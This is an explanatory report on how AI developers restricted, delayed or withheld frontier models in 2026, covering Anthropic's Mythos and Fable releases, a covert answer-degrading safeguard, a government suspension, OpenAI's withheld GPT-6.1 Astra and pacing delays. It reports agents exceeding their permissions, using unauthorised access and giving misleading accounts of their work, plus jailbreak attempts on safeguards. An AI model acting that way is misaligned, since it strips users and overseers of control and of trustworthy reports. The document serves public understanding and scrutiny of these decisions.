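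Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had repaired them yet. They admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published cryptographic hashes of some reports, as Partnership on AI had suggested for delayed papers, and promised to reveal each report once the flaw was fixed, or at most 135 days after telling the people responsible. The hashes prevent Anthropic from changing those reports unnoticed, but many of the flaws have no hash.

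The "thousands" figure is an extrapolation from a sample. Mythos Preview rated the severity of its own findings, and security contractors hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the reports by hand. Their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the pattern held, the remaining findings would include over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

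That is a reasonable estimate, but the 198 were probably not a random sample, because Anthropic's procedure is to send contractors the flaws that look most severe. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain how severe the unchecked flaws were. The general announcement gave the number and left that caution to a different post, whereas OpenAI had included its doubts about GPT-2 near the end of a long post.

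In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the security blog flyingpenguin attacked Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of newly found flaws. It complained that the 244-page system card has no count or list of these flaws and no false-alarm rate, and that it uses the word "thousands" only once, about something else. This criticism is fair to the system card but less fair to Anthropic's evidence as a whole, because the technical post gave the contractors' results and explained how automatic tools confirm many flaws of this kind. Still, readers had to work through that second, much more technical document to learn how Anthropic had arrived at its most quoted claim.

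The number also measured the model's ability to find flaws, which was less worrying than its ability to exploit them. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had been most concerned by the model's skill at combining flaws into complete attacks, which are mainly useful to attackers, whereas defenders can use a list of flaws. Anthropic could have led with the Firefox comparison, which was smaller, easier to check and closer to its actual reason for limiting access.

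### Partners, conditions and omissions

Anthropic also published comments from its partners. According to hackermouse, Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, said that AI had "crossed a threshold" in how urgently people must protect critical infrastructure. He spoke about AI in general and gave no figures.

Partners had used the model, so they knew more than the public did. But they also stood to benefit, since they were getting free use of it and a security head start over their competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also offer the model to other participants through their cloud services. The partners' support still gave the announcement some credibility, because Apple, Google and Microsoft make operating systems and browsers, and the announcement said that all the major ones contained serious flaws. It is hard to see why these companies would have joined it if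 they thought that was false.

Anthropic said that wider access to models of this class would depend on safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, which it would first try on a less capable Opus model. Anthropic thus told readers what it was waiting for, as OpenAI had not done with Voice Engine, but it gave no date and no test that the safeguards had to pass. Its firmest promise was to report publicly within 90 days on what the partners had learned and repaired.

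Anthropic also didn't explain how it had chosen its partners or, apart from a route for open-source maintainers, how anyone else could apply. It gave the model's price after the free credits ran out, but didn't say whether the cost of running the model had influenced the restriction. It wrote about the security of democratic countries, but specifically offered help to "local, state, and federal representatives", which describes American officials. Foreign governments could learn from the announcement that their countries' banks and hospitals probably ran vulnerable software, but very little about what to do next.

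### Responses from outside the programme

Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes about AI, confirmed one of the thousands of flaws himself. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), he described finding the repair to OpenBSD, dated 25 March, and confirming that the surrounding code was 27 years old. This took little effort because Anthropic had named the software and the maintainers work in public.

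Willison also quoted maintainers who were not part of the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux developer who had complained about the secrecy around Spectre, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously bad until about a month earlier, when "the world switched" and good ones began to arrive. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Neither was talking about Mythos. Their experience made Anthropic's claim more believable and suggested that other models were not far behind.

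Willison, an outsider, thought the caution over Mythos was justified in this case, though he wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". He would have liked to use the model but accepted not having access.

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, while about 50 had Mythos Preview. It also acknowledged that the first group given access did not represent power, water, health care and communications well. A successful attack on these industries could hurt the general public, and many of their companies have fewer security staff than Apple or Google.

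In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had initially deemed such models "too dangerous to release", repeating the phrase used about GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic's announcement did not use those words, but they were a more accurate paraphrase of its position than of OpenAI's in 2019. OpenAI had said it was unsure about GPT-2, whereas Anthropic had said fairly plainly that widespread access to Mythos's abilities could do severe damage.

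### Marketing, or a shortage of computing power?

The evidence is against the charge of marketing if the charge means that Anthropic invented the danger. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That averages about 200 per partner. The figure isn't independent, but the partners included competitors who could have contradicted it.

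Finding a flaw makes people safer only once someone fixes it. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. The partners' results are therefore stronger evidence for the claim about the model's capabilities than for the claim that restricting it protected people.

By 12 July, Willison considered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model", as he wrote in *Fable gets another bump* (Willison, 2026). If OpenAI reached that class independently, Anthropic had probably described a real advance. The defenders' head start lasted about three months. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

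The milder version of the charge is that Anthropic gained from the restriction, which is almost certainly true. The announcement drew attention to its most powerful model and associated Anthropic with the largest technology companies. The files leaked in March included plans for a country-house retreat where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities, so Anthropic knew that exclusivity helps to sell. These gains don't make the danger less real, just as people need to know whether there is an epidemic even if a pharmaceutical company profits from the vaccine.

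The suspicion about computing power is harder to dismiss. In its leaked draft, Anthropic had called the model expensive to run, but it did not give this as a reason for restricting access in April. When it launched cheaper successors in June, it warned that it might not have enough capacity. Subscribers could use the new public model at no extra cost for two weeks, then had to pay separately until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* pointed out that Anthropic advertised the price as less than half of Mythos Preview's without mentioning that it was twice Claude Opus 4.8's.

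A shortage of computing capacity does not explain why partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, however. A company that was only short of capacity could have raised its price or limited each customer's use, and would have had no reason to forbid Apple from using the model for ordinary programming. The $100 million in free use is not evidence for or against a shortage. Divided among 50 organisations, it comes to about $2 million each at list price, which is generous to them but a small load compared with a public launch.

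After GPT-5.6 Sol appeared, Anthropic again postponed the date when subscribers would lose access to the public model, which Willison attributed to the competition. A rival's launch didn't give Anthropic more computing power, so its limit on access must have been partly a matter of priorities.

Safety and cost probably both favoured a small release in April. Anthropic could have admitted this at little risk. When OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, it openly gave revenue as one reason, which left critics less to expose.

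### From 50 partners to the public

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. It repeated that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built. As far as it knew, no other developer had built them either.

One week later, Anthropic released such a model to everyone. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it wrote that it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were "now robust enough for a general release". Anthropic never publicly reconciled this with its earlier statement, though companies prepare announcements in advance and the last tests may have ended between the two dates. According to Goldman, the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. This timing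 gave sceptics an obvious alternative explanation for the release.

The launch only partly reversed the April decision. The public got most of the new model's abilities, but the one that had worried Anthropic in April remained restricted. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) to detect requests about hacking and most topics in biology and chemistry. Those requests went to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and the user was notified. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and went only to Glasswing partners.

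Headlines can easily obscure that distinction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained the safeguards, but summarized the change as Anthropic going from thinking no safeguards were sufficient to a public release in under three months.

Anthropic gave decent evidence that the safeguards worked. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a method for using the model as if it had no safeguards, and nobody had earned the reward offered for one. Anthropic also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Publishing that result made the rest more credible, because a company that was only advertising would have left it out.

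Independent testers had more trouble after the launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the model refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic now required customers to let it keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic wanted those records so it could catch people attacking the safeguards. But testers couldn't be sure that their questions would stay private, so the policy discouraged the outside checks that would have made Anthropic's claims easier to believe.

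### Weaker answers without notice

In the launch post, Anthropic said its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). It promised to tell users whenever a classifier passed their request to the older model. It did not mention a fourth area, in which it gave users no such notice.

Fable 5 still answered requests for help building the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers less useful without telling users. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) quoted the original wording on 10 June, after another developer drew attention to it.

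The paragraph caused an uproar within hours of the launch. Many of the critics were researchers and policy specialists who might have been expected to sympathise with a safety measure, and their complaints varied.

| Critic | Main objection | Does a visible refusal answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dean Ball, a former White House adviser | Anthropic weakened answers without telling users | Yes |
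| Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models | Anthropic took away a tool he needs for his work, and did it covertly | Partly |
| Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group fast.ai | Anthropic keeps for itself the help it denies to others | No |
| Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher | Concentrating such abilities in one company slows science | No |

Concealment did damage well beyond the 0.03%. Programmers ordinarily respond to a bad answer by blaming the model or rewriting the question, but once they know that some bad answers are deliberate, anyone working on AI has to wonder about all of them. Dent reported that users also worried that they had paid for answers Anthropic had weakened. Ball wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". He didn't need to show that this was Anthropic's motive, because the policy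 looked like one that a lab with that motive would adopt.

Anthropic ended the concealment on 10 June. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 in a way users could see, and developers who used the model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could launch sooner and interfere with fewer innocent requests. When Anthropic abandoned this approach, it warned that more harmless requests would now trigger the safeguard. The argument for hiding it is serious, but it only explains why Anthropic would hide *when* the safeguard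 acted. Anthropic could have disclosed the safeguard in the launch post and still kept each intervention invisible. Researchers would still have been angry, but they would have known about the safeguard before they paid.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal entirely. The change did not address Howard's objection, because Anthropic could still use its own best model to build the next one.

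Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, and it admitted that it was unsure how severe that risk was. It also said that its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Both reasons may be sincere, but the second is commercial, and the revised *System Card* (2026) for the two models still has a heading about "competitive use safeguards". That phrase could reinforce a suspicion that the company was protecting its business.

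Anthropic was open about the correction. Within two days it had rewritten the passage and recorded the replacement in the card's list of changes. But the list does not include the old wording, so readers who want to judge what Anthropic originally did have to rely on copies such as Willison's.

### The government's turn to withhold

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

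This time the government kept its evidence secret, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, and argued that the one it had reviewed was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some of its users had asked Anthropic for much the same thing that week.

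The developer Reece (2026) wrote that Anthropic had spent months telling everyone that its model was dangerous, and "now they're annoyed that we believed them." The remark is a bit unfair, because the April warning was about a model without strong safeguards and the order covered a version that had them. There is also no public evidence that the warning led to the order. But Reece identified a real difficulty, because an official who remembers one thing about Mythos will remember that it can break into any operating system, and Anthropic then needs a much longer explanation of why Fable is different.

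The government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 to some users after about two weeks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

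### How OpenAI and Google described similar restrictions

OpenAI had started limiting access to its hacking tools before Anthropic did. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it classified as "high capability" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still released the model, and it opened a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, where users could verify their identity to get help with more sensitive security work. A week after the Glasswing announcement, it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a public model that it had trained to refuse fewer security requests.

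OpenAI presented its programme mainly as a way to give more people access, while Anthropic had presented Glasswing as a way to hold a model back. The difference was real in April, when the public could use GPT-5.4 but no version of Mythos. By June it had mostly gone, because both companies sold a public model with safeguards and gave approved defenders a less restricted version.

Google was a Glasswing partner and offered Mythos Preview to other participants through its cloud service, but it also did its own security work. This included CodeMender, an AI system for repairing software that it had announced in October 2025. At first, Google kept CodeMender in-house, and its researchers checked the system's repairs before sending them to the maintainers of open-source projects. This approach avoids having to decide whom to trust with the tool, and it gives maintainers repairs they can use immediately.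 But Google has to do the checking, which was also the bottleneck for Anthropic and its partners.

By the summer, Anthropic was planning a "trusted access program", almost the name OpenAI had used since February. OpenAI's programme was open to individuals who verified their identity, whereas Anthropic at first chose its partners itself and restricted them to defensive work. In October, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by opening three tiers of access that security teams could apply for.

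OpenAI and Anthropic had no common measure of danger. OpenAI tied its restrictions to a level in its framework, while Anthropic had said that its policy did not require the restriction on Mythos Preview. Willison had to use Anthropic's product names to describe how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was.

A phrase such as "limited access" could also leave unclear who had made the decision. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgement and had shut down Fable 5 under a legal order. In each case, some customers could not use a model, and those who wanted to know whether to blame the company, the government or the danger had to look up the history of that restriction.

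## OpenAI and Anthropic delay new models, autumn 2026

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview because people might misuse it. By autumn 2026, developers were also holding models back because of how the models behaved on their own. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On 30 November, Dario Amodei disclosed several delays at Anthropic in an essay, and news reports disagreed about what he had decided.

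### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

This was OpenAI's second slowdown in two months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited two reasons for caution. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI paused only parts of its work on Astra, and the pause may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model over hacking risks. OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra.

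OpenAI planned to follow this within weeks with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the Wall Street Journal reported that it had dropped the launch. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised that report and added that the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. A model used this way is called an agent, and it may open files, run programs and use accounts on someone's behalf. According to *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had missed the company's standard for staying within the scope of a task, acting only with authorisation and reporting its actions openly.

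Suppose an office worker asks an agent to update a sales report, and the agent needs a file it has no permission to open. An agent that stays in scope stops and tells the worker. If the agent instead finds a colleague's password and uses it to open the file, it exceeds its authorisation, even though it is still trying to do what the worker asked. If it then reports only that it updated the sales figures, the worker has no reason to look for a problem.

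OpenAI could have used an example like this. It could also have published a comparison, because it already tested models for this kind of behaviour. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". If OpenAI had published GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests, readers could have seen whether the new model behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra or had only failed to improve enough. The difference would have mattered to customers who had just given GPT-6 Astra access to their files.

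OpenAI explained its decision mainly through remarks to newspapers, so reporters had no single full statement to work from. They disagreed about whether OpenAI still meant to release the model. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) implied that it would arrive later. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026), citing The New York Times, suggested that it would not. Reporters would probably have agreed if OpenAI had given them a new release date or named a test the model still had to pass.

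They also described the fault in very different terms. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, while according to Gangwar's full headline it "lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission". Both could be describing the same tests. But the public had no examples of the agent's behavior, so readers could not tell whether it was closer to leaving a failed step out of a summary or to hiding a break-in, which would be much more alarming.

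### What outside experts made of it

The next day, the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers expert comments for journalists, published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short. But he wanted independent oversight and a way for outsiders to learn how OpenAI had made the decision. He also said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation, so he offered his own interpretation.

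Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as a small step and wanted governments to lead regulation. He was tired of hearing about slowdowns, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see." Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that testing agents one at a time can miss problems that appear when many work together.

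Baronchelli thought the danger from such agents was real, but said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. The experts agreed that a company should withhold a model that fails its safety tests, but they took OpenAI's word that this one had failed, so their support does not independently confirm that it did.

GPT-6.1 Astra does not seem to have been released since, and there seems to be no public account of what OpenAI did with it. The company may have retrained it, used parts of the work in a later model or abandoned it. Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying cause, so a developer needs to show that the improvement carries over to other situations. OpenAI could still publish a system card for the withheld model. Without one, outsiders can compare later models with GPT-6 Astra but cannot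 tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released.

### Three decisions in one essay

Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up. His second essay, of 30 November, was partly a progress report. It ran to more than 4,000 words and put his proposals for new laws before the section on what Anthropic itself had done.

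That later section contained three decisions to delay something. Each concerned a different stage in the life of a model.

| What Anthropic delayed | Amodei's reason | When the delay ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of its next model | To protect the model weights better and improve the model's alignment | January at the earliest, later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers improve |
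| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | He gave no date |

(Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend and value. "Frontier" models are the most advanced ones. Misuse classifiers are systems like the ones that screen requests to Claude Fable 5.)

The training delay affects a model that does not exist yet. A longer wait for releases affects customers much sooner, and a limit on internal use affects Anthropic's own staff. Amodei did not name the models in the second and third rows. He also left unclear which measures were still in force when he wrote. He said that Anthropic had "recently paused" general releases "until we can improve" its classifiers, which could describe a pause that was continuing or one that had ended once the classifiers had improved. He described the limit on internal use entirely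 in the past tense.

### How the reports mixed them up

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, combined all three decisions into one. He wrote that Anthropic was delaying the public release of its latest model and limiting its use by employees, and that this gave researchers six more weeks to build protections. But the six-week delay applied only to training the next model. The passage he then quoted, about releases and internal use, shows that the release pause had a different reason and no fixed length. Since he misread the essay even while quoting the relevant passage, its layout probably contributed to his mistake.

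Other reports focused on one decision. Eadicicco's story accurately described the pause on general releases, and AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) also presented the news as a slowdown in releases. Many other reports described a training delay. Readers who saw both kinds of report could easily have thought that the reporters disagreed, when they were reporting different decisions.

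Even accurate reports could mislead people who saw only the headline. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) made January sound like a launch date, but it was the month Anthropic hoped to begin training. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) specified in the summary, but not the headline, that the delay was to training. The Associated Press put the training delay in its headline, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) repeated it. However, "latest" is slightly inaccurate, because customers would take it to mean a model they can already use.

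OpenAI had given reporters so little information that their accounts differed, while Amodei gave them a long text that mentioned three decisions in different places. He called the models in all three "frontier" or "next" models, and he introduced the release pause as an example of costly choices Anthropic had made. A few sentences at the top of his text would have prevented most of the confusion: "We will start training our next model in January instead of November. Separately, we have postponed some launches until we can block misuse better. You can keep using our current models."

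### The statement that nothing had gone wrong

Amodei wrote that the training delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the whole passage on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety post.

Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, had reported an earlier pause on 1 September, which did follow incidents. If Amodei had announced another pause without saying whether an incident had prompted it, many people would have assumed that one had.

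But his statement covered only the training delay. Anthropic had paused releases because it found that its classifiers fell below the standard it wanted, a specific shortcoming fairly close to OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The statement also did little to settle that weekend's rumours about a code-breaking discovery, because a discovery is not an incident. Readers therefore could not conclude from it that nothing unusual was happening at Anthropic.

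The statement also left Amodei with no concrete event to cite as the reason for the delay. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. That is a sensible reason to wait, but outsiders cannot judge whether six weeks is enough without knowing the new standard.

### Costly restraint or positioning

Amodei argued that six weeks is "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, for example, it would lose almost half its lead, assuming the competitor kept going at full speed. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought that OpenAI had also lost about six weeks to safety problems that autumn. If he is right, the delay may have reduced Anthropic's lead over OpenAI only slightly, although Anthropic would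 still have lost ground to other companies.

Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to use its computers for post-training, the later stage that makes a raw model useful, in which case it would have waited until January anyway. Jacob Young replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a trick. His argument is plausible if many employees know the original schedule, but it only rules out a fairly blatant deception. Anthropic could have had several reasons for waiting, and staff might not think it dishonest to announce the most admirable one.

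Anthropic's staff transfers are better evidence that it is making a sacrifice. Nolan reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for customers. It did this before it began transferring the more than 100 employees mentioned in the essay. A company would not need to make such transfers just to cover a gap in its training schedule.

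The case that Anthropic used the delay to improve its standing with critics, lawmakers and new shareholders rests mostly on timing. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That day, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against letting AI models build better versions of themselves. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Voters had also just elected a Congress that seemed likely to regulate AI more strictly. Anthropic's shares rose on the morning of the announcement.

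Amodei was open about wanting the attention. He has long described a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to make others copy them. In the essay, he wrote that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

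If that strategy works, a well-publicised delay does more good than one nobody hears about. Publicity is therefore not evidence that the delay is insincere. A sceptic could more usefully ask what Anthropic gave up, and whether it would have done so without an audience. The limit on internal use is a little evidence that it would have, since Anthropic had apparently imposed the limit before telling the public.

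Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, objects to the strategy itself in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but staying in the lead pushes everyone else to develop AI faster. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. This makes its record harder to use as evidence, because a forced delay and a voluntary one can look the same.

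OpenAI also had a self-interested reason to withhold the model. *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026) reported the decision together with the company's apology for its response to AI breaches of Australian government systems. Another agent that exceeded its permissions would have been terrible for OpenAI, so even a company that cared only about its reputation might have withheld the model. Waiting was also easier because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before.

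The accusation of hype doesn't fit OpenAI's decision well. Saying that a model is too good at hacking also advertises its power, but OpenAI said that its agent ignored its limits and gave misleading accounts of its work, which makes it sound defective. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing that fault, so the announcement is fairly good evidence that the fault existed. It is little evidence of how much OpenAI would sacrifice for safety when its reputation was not at risk.

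### How much the delay would achieve

Some safety researchers were willing to believe that Anthropic's delay was genuine but thought it would make little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, to estimate that the six-week delay in pretraining pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is delayed.

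The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help build later ones did better in the same forecast. If developers kept to it the whole time AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These figures are medians, are very uncertain, and assume that developers apply the wait to every improved model.

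Anthropic's 14-day wait is a weak signal of sincerity, but given Lifland's result, it may slow dangerous progress more than the training delay that made the headlines. The training delay is easier to explain and sounds more dramatic, since companies rarely postpone a whole new generation of models.

However, Amodei said the training delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to make the weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, rather than to slow progress. Six weeks could be valuable for that work even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. Lifland's forecast does not measure that benefit. To judge the delay by its stated purpose, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic improved before it started training.

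Lifland called the essay as a whole "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". He wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, so a better explanation of the six-week delay would not resolve their disagreement.

### The two announcements side by side

| | OpenAI on GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's essay |
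| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason | The model exceeded its tasks and permissions and did not report its actions accurately | A higher standard for security and alignment before training, and weak misuse classifiers before release |
| Scope | One model, shortly before launch | Training of the next model, general release of new ones and internal use of one |
| Duration | No clear date | At least six weeks for training, no fixed length for the others |
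| Condition for ending | No public test | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress, and better classifiers |
| Outside check | No published confirmation of the test results | Embedded evaluators, but no published confirmation of the delays |

OpenAI gave the more concrete reason, and most people can understand why they would not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then gives a misleading account of its actions. Anthropic gave better information about timing because it named a month and said what might make it wait longer. A good announcement would include both a concrete reason and these details about timing, and neither company would have had to reveal anything dangerous to do so.

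The companies were just as vague about the standard a model has to meet. In August, OpenAI had named a level in its published framework, but in September it explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed "the bar". In November, Amodei wrote of holding Anthropic to "a higher standard of safety". Readers could not look up either standard, so each company could decide later whether it had met its own.

Anthropic has an advantage in outside checks if it chooses to use it. According to Johnson, its embedded evaluators include METR (which tests what advanced models can do), SecureBio (which works on biological risks) and the consulting firm Accenture. These evaluators could answer Archimedes' question by finding out when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining and whether its computers would have been ready. They could publish the answer in a sentence or two without revealing how the next model works.

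## The encryption findings of November and December 2026

On 30 November, later on the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic published papers on a theoretical weakness in a new kind of encryption, which engineers are introducing to protect data from future computers. Two days later, the US government revealed that AI companies had also found problems with encryption that people use now. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that they had made this second discovery, but kept the details secret. For most of the week nobody in authority said plainly that there were two findings, so people used facts about one to judge the other.

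### Two different weaknesses

Most private communication online depends on public-key cryptography. It lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key, and one prove its identity to the other. Each system relies on a mathematical problem that is easy to create but very hard to solve. In RSA, one of the oldest systems, a computer multiplies two very large prime numbers, and an attacker has to recover them from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys.

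A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one yet. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to find a particular hidden point in the grid, which is extremely hard in so many dimensions.

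The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of cryptographers who assess reported breaks, reviewed Anthropic's published papers, which are about lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the main result is a new way for a quantum computer to attack "structured" lattices, the efficient kind that two NIST standards use. In practice, the new attack is far slower than earlier ones, which are themselves far from feasible. It would need far more than 2^1000 operations to break even the smallest versions of the two standards.

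The result matters because it concerns how quickly the difficulty of an attack grows with the size of the problem. As a simplified example, suppose that solving a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps. Doubling the size from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2^256 to 2^512 steps. If a new method takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, the same doubling raises the work only from 2^64 to 2^81. Anthropic's attack has this slower kind of growth, but additional factors make the number of steps so large that the attack is useless at present. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep each structured component at a size of 256 and gain strength by adding more components, so the slower growth doesn't directly threaten them. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break.

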